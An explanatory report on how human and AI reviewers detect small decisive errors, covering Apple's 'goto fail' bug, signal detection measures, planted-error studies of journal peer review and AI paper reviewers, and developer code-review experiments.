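# Detecting small errors that decide correctness: human raters, reward models, AI critics, debate and code review

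## Small errors that change the answer, and how detection is measured

Supervising the work of people, and now of AI systems, consists largely of reading it and deciding whether it is right. Some errors make this hard because they barely change how the work looks. One swapped word, one repeated line of code or one false step in a proof can make the whole thing wrong even when the rest is correct. Researchers measure how well human and machine reviewers catch such errors, and many of their measures come from the psychology of perception.

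A well-documented example is the "goto fail" bug, which Apple fixed in a February 2014 security update for its phones and tablets. According to the advisory, *About the security content of iOS 7.0.6*, an attacker with a privileged position on a network could capture or modify data on connections protected by SSL/TLS, the encryption behind "https" web addresses. The update fixed the bug by "restoring missing validation steps".

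The programmer Adam Langley explained what had gone wrong in *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), on the blog ImperialViolet. When a device opens a secure connection, the server sends a certificate that establishes its identity. Often it also sends a temporary key for the session, with a signature that ties the key to the certificate. Apple's code checked that signature in a series of steps. After each one came the same instruction: if the step returned an error, jump to the end of the function (a point labelled "fail"), clean up and report the error. One of these jumps appeared twice:

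```
if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.update(&hashCtx, &signedParams)) != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
```

In the C programming language, an "if" without braces governs only the next statement, so the first jump depends on the test above it, but the second always runs despite its indentation. Because the last step succeeded, the variable `err` is zero, meaning "no error". The function skips the remaining steps, including the signature check, and reports success. An attacker could sign with any key, or not sign at all, and the device would accept the connection.

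Connections to honest servers still worked, so ordinary use didn't reveal the flaw. Langley compiled a stripped-down version of the code using two common compilers with their standard warnings switched on, and neither produced a warning. *The Apple goto fail vulnerability* (Wheeler, 2014) reports that the flaw was already present in iOS 6, released in September 2012, so it was in a public product for about seventeen months.

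The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Was the iOS SSL Flaw Deliberate?*, called the flaw "subtle, and hard to spot while scanning the code", but Wheeler thinks just about any manual review would have found it, especially if somebody had corrected the indentation first. Both men already knew which line to look at, and Apple has not explained why its own checks missed the flaw. Settling such a disagreement takes an experiment in which the reviewers do not know where the error is, or whether there is one.

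### Size and consequence

A small decisive error, like the Apple bug, changes little of the wording or code but makes the whole answer, program or argument wrong. Conversely, large edits commonly leave correctness unchanged. Re-indenting an entire C file, for example, can change every line without changing what the program does.

No simple measure of how much two inputs differ on the surface can show whether the difference matters. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. If a distance measure always placed inputs of the same true category closer together than inputs of different categories, anyone could classify a new input by giving it the category of the nearest labelled input. Building such a measure is therefore as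 hard as the classification task itself.

Their experiments on images of handwritten digits show the effect of using a crude distance. Changing 20 pixels can make people see a 5 instead of a 3, while a model trained to resist small changes still answers 3. One model was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change below a fixed size. The researchers then altered images by hand, staying within that size, until people read a different digit. The model agreed with people on 12% of the altered images.

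A good overseer should therefore keep its verdict when somebody rewords or reformats the work, and change it when an edit changes the right answer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities in seven AI judges, models that deliver verdicts on text. The judges had to say whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They kept their verdicts on 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that, according to human annotators, changed the right answer. The first figure means little alone, since a judge that returned the same verdict on everything would score 100%.

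Models that write code have a related weakness. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 problems from the programming practice site LeetCode and used a model to swap a pivotal word in each, such as "max" for "min", up to ten times in a row. Six models, including the one that had made the swaps, then solved the altered problems, and the researchers ran their programs against the tests for the original problems. A program that still passed had very likely solved the original problem instead of the altered one. Only 54% of programs failed the original tests when the prompt kept its descriptive function name, compared with about two thirds when a neutral placeholder replaced the name.

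The 54% is a rough number. Between 8% and 15% of problems went unsolved even before any edit, so some apparent reactions are ordinary failures. A few altered problems may also have remained compatible with the old tests, which would hide some real reactions. The figure pools prompts with one flip and prompts with ten, and reactions became more common as the flips accumulated. The models date from mid-2025, and the experiment tested them on writing code, not reviewing it. The most useful finding for oversight is probably that a familiar function name led the models back to the original problem. A reviewer who recognises a standard proof or a stock piece of code might make the same mistake, though the experiment does not test that.

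Many kinds of overseers have to catch small errors that decide whether work is correct. Peer reviewers read manuscripts for scientific journals, and AI models have begun to read them too. Developers check one another's code, usually in a diff, which shows the lines a change adds and removes. Human raters judge a model's answers, and their approval is used to train it. A reward model learns from such preferences to score answers, including answers that differ by a single word, and its scores are used to train another model or select among its outputs. A critic is a model that writes down what is wrong with an answer. AI code reviewers comment on a pull request, a proposed change to a code base, before anyone merges it. AI graders mark mathematical proofs. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, the person or model that gives the final verdict. In consultancy,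 a comparison condition, the judge hears only one adviser. One debate rule penalises arguments that a single false claim could overturn.

### Hits, false alarms and matched pairs

Three rates describe how well a reviewer detects errors. The hit rate, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Precision is the share of the reviewer's flags that point to real errors, and it depends on how common errors are as well as on the reviewer. If a thousand answers are all correct, even a careful reviewer who flags any of them has a precision of zero, because every flag is a false alarm.

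The cleanest way to measure the first two rates is with matched pairs, a correct version and a flawed version that are otherwise nearly identical. Both have the same length, tone and topic, so a reviewer cannot score well by reacting to those. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned an older idea into a systematic method. Experts take an item from a language test and change it slightly so that the right answer changes. For example, they change "two dogs" in a caption to "three dogs", so that it no longer fits its photograph. A model gets credit only if it judges every version correctly. Across ten existing tests, models did worse on the altered items than on the originals, by up to 25%. A bad score proves that a model has missed a distinction, but a model with a good score may still miss distinctions that weren't tested,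 because nobody can write every nearby variant.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 114 matched pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The models saw one module at a time and had to call it correct or buggy. On hit rate alone, GPT-4.1 ranked slightly above Claude Haiku 5.5, catching 98.2% of the buggy modules against 96.5%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct modules, against 1.8% for Haiku, and it got both modules in a pair right only 40% of the time, against 95% for Haiku.

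A reviewer can also flag a buggy module without finding the real defect. When Mahmud had the models' explanations checked, the models had identified the real defect in 94% of all correct detections. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41% of them.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for flagging

Reviewers differ in how well they can tell flawed work from sound work, and also in how much suspicion they need before they speak up. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. It treats each item as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Flawed items give more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever lies above a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units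 of their spread. The threshold's position, written c, is its distance from the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag errors.

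Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 answers, 50 of which are flawed. Reviewer A has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Reviewer B has a hit rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers caught, of 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Correct answers flagged, of 950 | 95 | about 10 |
| Precision | 27% | about 61% |
| d′ | about 1.8 | about 1.8 |
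| c | about 0.4 | about 1.4 |

For A, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, a difference of 1.80. For B, z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.01) is −2.33, a difference of 1.81. The two reviewers therefore distinguish good answers from bad about equally well, but A flags answers on weaker evidence. A ranks first by hit rate and B ranks first by precision, but neither ranking measures that ability. Moving from B to A catches 20 more flawed answers and raises about 85 more false alarms, so A is the better choice if a missed error does more than about four times as much harm as a false alarm. Plain accuracy is a poor guide here because a reviewer who approved everything unread would score 95%, compared with about 96% for B and 89% for A.

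The same formula gives the hardware reviewers a d′ of about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 3.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a real difference in ability that the hit rates did not show.

An overseer's threshold for rejection can also shift without a change in its ability to detect errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI overseers to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's stated requirements. Some recommendations came with a long account of the checks that the recommending assistant had supposedly carried out. As the accounts grew more detailed, the overseers' accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. They caught at least 99% of the errors throughout, but their false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%, so they had clearly shifted towards rejection. Their d′ rose from 2.4 to 2.7, but this small rise means little because a few misses would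 change d′ a good deal when hit rates are so near 100%.

The simple formula assumes that the evidence from flawed items and the evidence from correct items are equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the model without this assumption. If the evidence from flawed answers had a spread 1.25 times that of correct ones, the same two pairs of rates would put A somewhat ahead of B, with distances of about 1.9 and 1.7 in units of the correct answers' spread. To tell which assumption holds, researchers need more than a single pair of rates. They need the reviewer's performance at several thresholds, which they can get by asking for confidence ratings.

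### Planted and natural errors

Measuring any of these rates requires knowing which items are wrong. Testers can insert errors on purpose, which is called planting them. They can then keep an untouched copy as the other half of a matched pair, and vary the size or type of the error while holding the rest fixed. Testers can instead collect natural errors, which arose in ordinary work and were discovered later.

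Planted errors may differ from the ones people make. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) notes that bugs inserted by software can have odd variable names or logic that does not fit the surrounding program, either of which could tip off a reviewer. Mahmud measured this effect on 42 circuit designs that each existed with both a real bug, left by an AI code generator, and a planted one, usually a single changed operator. Across all 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. The false alarm rate on the shared correct version hardly differed. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, whereas a generator's bug sits in code that the model wrote to look right. Hit rates on planted errors therefore probably overstate how well reviewers detect real ones, at least when the errors are planted mechanically.

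Natural errors avoid that problem but have others. A collection of them includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so it leaves out the best-hidden ones and the hit rate can again be too high. The rest of the work may also contain errors that nobody has found yet, and a reviewer who flags one will be marked down for a false alarm. Labels can be wrong too. Six of the "buggy" modules that Mahmud first collected worked correctly and failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator, and those six accounted for half of the apparent misses. The corrected version may also have been in an AI reviewer's training data, a possibility that Mahmud raises for 97 of the 114 designs.

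How often errors occur affects human reviewers too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. False alarms rose from 20% in routine work to 27% in the session, though that difference could be chance. The pattern fits radiologists needing stronger evidence to flag a case when cancer is rare. That may not fully explain the results, since the rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, and the radiologists in the session knew they were taking part in a study.

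In many tests of reviewers, half of the items are flawed, as is always the case with matched pairs. If reviewers of text and code behave like these radiologists, they will miss a larger share of errors in ordinary work, where errors are rare, than such tests suggest. Airport security officers show the same tendency, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it "particularly stubborn" despite attempts to remove it through training or design.

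## Scientific papers with planted errors, read by journal reviewers and by AI

Before publishing a paper, a scientific journal usually sends the manuscript to a few specialists, who comment on it and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Editors rely on this peer review to catch mistakes, but they seldom learn how many it misses, because nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in an ordinary manuscript. Experimenters can instead plant known errors in a manuscript and count how many the reviewers find. Researchers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, tested several hundred of its reviewers this way two decades ago, and other groups have given AI systems similar tests since 2025.

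### The *BMJ* trial

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested whether short training improves reviewing. They took three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives which treatment so that the groups start out alike. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted 14 errors of method into each paper, nine major and five minor. Just over 600 reviewers agreed to take part. The reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study.

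In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), the average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how patients were assigned to groups. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

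Reviewers also varied considerably in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing and peer review, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors found in the first paper. If all reviewers had been equally likely to find any given error, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Some reviewers were therefore more skilled or more thorough than others.

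The reviewers were better at deciding whether to reject a paper than at finding its errors. The researchers considered all three papers bad enough to reject, and 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second one, although they had found only 2.13 of its nine major errors on average. One serious error can justify a rejection, and a paper with nine gives a reviewer many chances to find one. A reviewer with an independent 29% chance of finding each error would find at least one of nine about 95% of the time. But a small decisive error may well be the only thing wrong with a paper, and the same reviewer would then have only a 29% chance of finding it.

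However, error counts may understate what reviewers can do, because some stop looking once they have found enough to reject a paper. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, described an earlier test in which none of 300 reviewers found more than five of the eight planted errors. One of those reviewers later wrote to *Times Higher Education* that their review had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted them.

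Training briefly helped reviewers find slightly more errors. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full day of teaching, another received a package to study at home, and a third received nothing. On the second paper, two to three months later, the home-study group found 3.14 major errors on average, the taught group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. On the third paper the averages were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, in the same order, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often, but every test paper deserved rejection, so the trial cannot show whether training made them better at recognising bad papers or merely harsher.

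### Checklists and reminders

A checklist costs less than a training course and tells reviewers what to look for as they read, but the evidence for it is weak. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of randomised trials, found little sign that either training or checklists improve reviews. Adding a statistician to the usual reviewers looked more promising. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* describes an experiment at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* that tested both checklists and statisticians. The editors randomly assigned manuscripts to clinical reviewers alone, clinical reviewers with a checklist, clinical reviewers plus a statistician, or clinical reviewers with both. Adding a statistician improved the reporting in the articles.

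Another approach is to check manuscripts against reporting guidelines, which list what a paper should disclose. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* mentions a trial in which an additional review of this kind may have produced small improvements, but the result was inconclusive. In a trial covering 533 manuscripts, some reviewers were reminded to check ten reporting items. They asked authors to clarify 21.1% of the items, compared with 13.1% for reviewers who got no reminder. But the difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points among published papers when the researchers counted only the changes authors made.

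These experiments measured how complete the papers were or how good the reviews were, not how many planted errors reviewers caught. They suggest that a reminder can prompt reviewers to ask for missing information, but they did not test whether it would help reviewers notice a false statement. The AI experiments give better evidence on that.

### Statements that contradict the rest of the paper

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. An AI model proposed the edits. Automated screening and a further check then confirmed that a reviewer could detect them, usually because the evidence against the altered sentence remained elsewhere in the manuscript. Alharbi gives these examples:

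| Kind of error | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | "a 2.25× speed-up" | "a 2.5× speed-up" |
| Invalid statistic | "significantly outperforms the baseline" | "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)" |
| Overstated claim | "performs comparably to prior methods" | "consistently surpasses all prior methods" |
| Reversed method | "we train on distinct splits with no overlap" | "we train and evaluate on the same split" |
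| Reversed trend | "accuracy improves with depth" | "accuracy degrades with depth" |
| Misdescribed figure | a sentence describing the loss in a graph as "decreasing monotonically" | the same sentence, with the loss now "increasing after epoch 10" |

The reviewers were two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, both well behind the best systems of 2026. When Alharbi simply asked for a review, they detected 12.1% of the errors. Pixtral-Large caught about 70% of the invalid statistics, but neither model ever caught a reversed trend. The examples suggest that this is because a reader has to check a sentence like "Accuracy degrades with depth" against the tables to see that it is wrong. The error in the altered sentence about significance is visible from the sentence alone, since researchers conventionally call a result significant only if its p-value is below 0.05.

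Telling the models to make comparisons, such as checking numbers in the abstract against those in the results, raised detection to 22.2% of the errors. Giving them the figures along with the text lowered detection, although some errors concerned the figures. In half of the reviews written without access to the figures, the models described figures anyway. Their ratings of overall quality were also poor. Working from the text alone, they gave every group of manuscripts an average score between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances.

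People also find this kind of cross-checking hard. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial that mentions a test in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) built an AI reviewer to follow a claim through a paper. It reads one section at a time and keeps a log of claims, open questions and findings. When a later section supports or undermines a claim, the reviewer updates the entry, and it uses the log to decide what to read next. They tested it on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. It listed the error among the paper's weaknesses in 27% of them. The best competing system, whose underlying model was about 50 times as large, did so in 21%, or roughly seven fewer papers.

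In some of its misses, ProReviewer recorded the planted error in its log but left it out of the final review. A hit rate based on final reviews therefore depends on both finding an error and judging it important enough to mention.

### Tests with stronger models

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a wider range of papers, from econometrics to genomics. A program picked out equations, theorems, proofs and paragraphs that could hold an error, and one AI model rewrote some of them. A second model then discarded edits that looked like typing mistakes or contradicted nothing else in the paper. This left 3,365 planted errors in 74 papers. One of the researchers checked a sample of 40 and judged 33 to be real errors, two not to be errors and five unclear.

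Many of these edits are small errors that decide whether a statement is correct. An edit might change "≤" to "≥" or drop one condition from a theorem. For example, a continuous function on a compact set (in simple cases, a closed interval of finite length) is bounded, but the statement is false without "compact".

The strongest models read 24 of the papers. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when it received a whole paper and a single instruction to list the problems. It caught 71.6% inside OpenAIReview, a system from the Chicago Human+AI Lab that Nguyen and colleagues also run as a public website. OpenAIReview gives the model one passage at a time, together with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the paper's definitions, equations and claims. The benefit depended on the type of error:

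| Errors caught by GPT-5.5 | Single instruction | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design or interpretation | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claims | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning in proofs | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Local edits to formulas and numbers | 45.8% | 47.3% |

Local edits were the hardest to catch, and the running summary helped little with them. A formula with a flipped sign usually still looks normal, and a reviewer may have to redo the derivation to see the problem. A separate breakdown for four cheaper models doesn't establish which type of error is harder to catch. It seems to show the reverse, with OpenAIReview catching 68% of computation errors and 49% of false claims, but its categories include every detection and omit 970 of the misses, so at least some of its rates are too high.

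For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 kinds, including wrong statistics, unjustified causal claims and measures that do not capture what they are supposed to. The models found nearly all the errors in the first set, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting information as well as altering it. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the sentence that explained how the authors had calculated their main measure.

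Eleven systems read the papers between March and June 2026 and together caught 93 of the errors. GPT-5.5, set to reason at length, caught 71, and the commercial service Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. Refine.ink, another commercial service, caught 57 at about $50 a paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5. The test is small, and Litvak checked only some of the planted errors and scoring decisions by hand, so differences of a few errors mean little.

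### Missing information

The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan before collecting data) and the authors' assurance that they had reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask about this.

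Alharbi's edits leave two contradictory statements in the paper, so a patient enough reader can find them by comparison. Cutting the word "compact" from a theorem also leaves a false statement in the text. Removing a disclosure, however, may leave only true statements, so the reviewer has to know what a paper of that kind normally contains to notice the omission. Litvak links the result to AbsenceBench, a test in which models compare an original document with an edited copy and say what is missing. Models do badly on it even though they see both versions, and a reviewer sees only the edited one.

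A list of expected items seems the natural way to help reviewers notice deletions, because it describes what a paper should contain when they have no original to compare it with. The trial of reminders for human reviewers fits this idea, since those reviewers asked for more of the missing items. None of these AI experiments tested whether such a list helps detect deletions. Alharbi's instruction to cross-check improved detection of contradictions, but there is little reason to expect it to reveal a missing item when the text contains nothing to check it against.

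### Why the hit rates range from 12% to 72%

Much of the range in hit rates comes from differences between the models. Nguyen and colleagues gave six models the same 24 papers and the same single instruction, and hit rates ran from 14.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 59.8% for GPT-5.5. Alharbi's two models belong to an older generation, and ProReviewer runs on a model small enough for a single graphics card, so their low rates are weak evidence of what the leading systems could do by late 2026.

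The way a system reads a paper also affects how many errors it catches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 31.0% of the errors with a single instruction and 55.8% inside OpenAIReview, nearly as many as GPT-5.5 caught without OpenAIReview. Part of the gain probably comes from writing more comments. Reviewer3 and another system, "coarse", did badly in this test, but Nguyen and colleagues think the hit rate may undervalue them because they try to pick out the most important points instead of listing everything. Fang and colleagues likewise asked for complete reviews, which also had to cover novelty and clarity and so had less room for errors in the paper.

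Results also vary by field. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 caught 92% of the errors in econometrics papers and 46% of those in computational complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science. In mathematics, GPT-5.5 caught 79% without OpenAIReview and 62% with it. These figures are rough because each field had only three papers.

A reviewer's hit rate depends partly on how many guesses the scoring rule allows. In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), AI models planted errors that undermined a central claim in machine-learning papers, producing 713 paper-error pairs. Five leading models of the time then each ranked the passages most likely to contain a serious error. GPT-5 included the planted error in its top three passages 19.2% of the time, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 15.7%, but in its top ten 39.1% of the time, about twice Gemini's 19.8%.

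The other experiments set no fixed number of guesses. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, a comment counted if it quoted the altered passage and a scoring model classified it as explaining the right error. Alharbi required a review to identify where the error was and what it was. An independent human check of 63 of those scoring decisions matched 92% of them, so careless scoring is unlikely to explain the low rates.

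GPT-5.5's 71% and the *BMJ* reviewers' 30% do not show that the model reviews papers better than doctors do. The papers and errors were different. The doctors spent about two hours on each paper and could stop when they had seen enough, whereas GPT-5.5 wrote an average of 51 comments on each of Litvak's papers. A fair comparison would give people and models the same altered papers and instructions.

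### False alarms

None of the AI experiments measured how often the reviewers objected to something correct. A reviewer can have a high hit rate and still raise many such false alarms, as GPT-4.1 did in the hardware test.

Litvak's figures show why the omission matters. Systems that caught more planted errors generally wrote more comments, and the better ones did not catch more per comment. GPT-5.5 with long reasoning wrote 512 comments and caught about 14 planted errors per 100 comments. Without reasoning, it wrote 704 comments and caught five fewer errors in total, a rate of about nine per 100. Reviewer3, which ranked last by hit rate, caught 24 per 100. These ratios do not measure precision, because the original papers also had faults and many of the other comments may be right. But some of the ranking may reflect how readily a system comments rather than how well it tells errors from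 correct work.

Nguyen and colleagues report two partial measures of false alarms. They ran OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 on unaltered conference papers, which they grouped as strong or weak by citations, awards and reviewers' scores. It made about 22 comments on each weak paper and still made about 16 on each strong one. On the public website, which ran on an older model, users voted for 407 comments and against 283. A model attributed 38% of the negative votes to false alarms and 17% to trivial complaints. Users voted on only 2.5% of comments, so these votes cannot be used to calculate the false alarm rate for all comments.

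The researchers have the original papers, so they could run each reviewer on both the original and the edited version. This would make part of the measurement easy, because a reviewer who raises the same objection to the original sentence has not detected the edit. Only experts can say whether an objection to a published paper is justified, so they would need to judge the remaining comments.

### Pooling several reviewers

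Journals ask more than one person to review a paper partly because different people notice different things. If reviewers miss errors independently of one another, the chance that all of them miss a given error is the product of their individual chances of missing it. For reviewers with hit rates h₁, h₂ and so on, the pooled hit rate is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

*BMJ* reviewers found on average about 29% of the major errors in the first paper, so by this formula three of them would together find 64%, or 5.7 of the nine. That estimate is too high, because some errors are harder than others for everybody, and extra reviewers often find the same easy errors again. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of three easy errors and a 13% chance of finding each of six hard ones. Each reviewer would still find 2.58 errors on average, but three reviewers would together find 94%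 of the easy errors and only 34% of the hard ones, or 4.9 errors in all.

The AI systems' misses overlap even more. If Litvak's eleven systems had missed errors independently, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100, but they missed seven. Nguyen and colleagues ran six models inside OpenAIReview, which together caught 83.3% of the errors, compared with about 99% expected if their misses were independent. Pooling still helped. The other ten systems caught 22 of the 29 errors that Litvak's best system missed, and the other five models in Nguyen's experiment caught about two fifths of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed.

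The gain depends on the reviewers being different. Litvak also ran each general-purpose model three times on the same papers and found no additional errors in the repeat runs. Combining those models raised the total to 91, and adding the two commercial services raised it to 93. People may add more than another model would. On the unaltered conference papers, Nguyen and colleagues found that human reviewers wrote 80% of the comments about novelty and other features of the paper as a whole, although they wrote only 39% of all comments. The AI systems concentrated on technical details.

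Pooling also adds up false alarms. The effect depends on how many reviewers must agree before anyone acts on an objection. Take two reviewers who each have a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and whose mistakes are independent:

| | One reviewer | Act if either objects | Act only if both object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 91% | 49% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

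Both rules separate good work from bad better than one reviewer does, and choosing between them mostly changes the threshold. If the two reviewers made exactly the same mistakes, all three columns would be identical.

Litvak's total of 93 uses the permissive rule, which counts a planted error as caught if any one system objects to it. The eleven systems wrote 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 39 for each planted error they caught. GPT-5.5 alone wrote about seven per error caught. Many of the 3,641 comments must repeat one another, and software can merge duplicates. Requiring two systems to agree would shorten the list further, but it would discard every error that only one system noticed, and catching those errors is the reason to pool systems.

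## Developers reviewing code that contains a planted vulnerability

In most software teams, a second developer reviews each change before the team merges it. The reviewer can easily miss a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) because the program still works in ordinary use, as Apple's did with the "goto fail" bug. Several research groups have planted vulnerabilities in code to find out how many developers notice them and whether telling developers what to look for helps.

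### An instruction to look for security problems

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 developers to review a 160-line Java change that let people register for a web service. Of these developers, 71% reported at least three years of professional development experience, and 65% reviewed code daily. The researchers wrote the change themselves so that no participant would already know the code, and they told participants to assume that it compiled and passed its tests.

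The change contained two vulnerabilities. First, when a database query failed, the error-handling code copied the whole query into a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. Second, the program hashed passwords, which means scrambling them so that a thief who steals the database cannot read them, with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly. The line that named MD5 would have looked almost the same with a secure algorithm in its place.

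The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. The first received no special instructions. The second was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and was given a definition of a vulnerability. The third received the same instructions and a checklist of 22 questions adapted from a list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security. The fourth received the same instructions and a checklist of seven questions, all relevant to the code change under review. Both checklists covered the two flaws.

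| Group | Developers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Instruction only | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and 7 tailored questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Of the 33 developers who did not receive the instruction, eight found one of the two flaws and none found both. Of the 117 who received it, 84 found at least one and 43 found both. Across both flaws, the detection rate was 12% without the instruction and 54% with it, about four and a half times as high. The paper's claim that instructed developers were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability is based on odds, the chance of finding a flaw divided by the chance of missing it.

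Many of the developers evidently knew enough to find the flaws but were looking for something else. Those without the instruction who missed the logged password most often explained that they had concentrated on other things, such as the code's structure or readability. The only one of this group who found it worked at a bank that warns its staff about sensitive information in logs.

Every developer saw the flawed version of the change, so the experiment did not measure a false alarm rate. The instruction may also have led developers to object to more of the sound code. That probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because they got credit only for pointing out the actual flaw, not for a vague suspicion about security. Before giving this instruction for every change, a company would still need to know how many groundless objections it produces and whether reviewers miss more ordinary bugs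 while thinking about attackers. The results don't answer the second question either, because the researchers had deliberately removed other problems from the change.

### Why the checklists added little

Developers with a checklist did about as well as those with the instruction alone. The hit rate for MD5 was seven points higher with the tailored list, but with about 40 developers in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The checklists could still have a modest benefit that this experiment was too small to detect. Both checklist groups also received the instruction, so the experiment did not test a checklist on its own.

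The developers' explanations suggest why a checklist has limited value. Some said that a question had made them reread a line they had skimmed, and three looked up MD5 as a result. But a question about the strength of the hashing algorithm helps only reviewers who know that MD5 is weak or look it up. Six developers who had a checklist and still missed MD5 blamed their lack of knowledge. One of them had considered the algorithm and judged it a good choice. A few others read the checklist only after finishing their review, or ignored it.

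Of the 76 developers with a checklist, 32 said it had helped, although ten of them said they could have found the flaws without it. Trials of checklists for journal reviewers were similarly discouraging.

### A recognisable pattern and a missing check

Whether developers notice a vulnerability also depends heavily on what kind it is. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) compared two flaws that both arise when a program uses what someone has typed without checking it first. The 146 developers did not know at the start that the study was about security.

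Eighty developers reviewed a code change that inserted an employee's ID directly into a database query. This allowed SQL injection, an attack covered in many textbooks, in which an attacker types text that alters the query. Another 66 reviewed a nearly identical change that accepted a whole number without checking its range, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number. In the first group, 65% found the vulnerability, compared with 21% in the second. Both changes also contained an ordinary bug, which 49% of the first group and 56% of the second found, so carelessness in the second group does not explain the gap.

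A reviewer can recognise SQL injection from a single line that builds a query by joining fixed text and a variable. The unchecked number is harder to spot because no line is wrong by itself. The reviewer has to imagine somebody entering a negative number, work out what the program would do with it, and notice that nothing prevents it. The AI reviewers of scientific papers had similar trouble with missing information.

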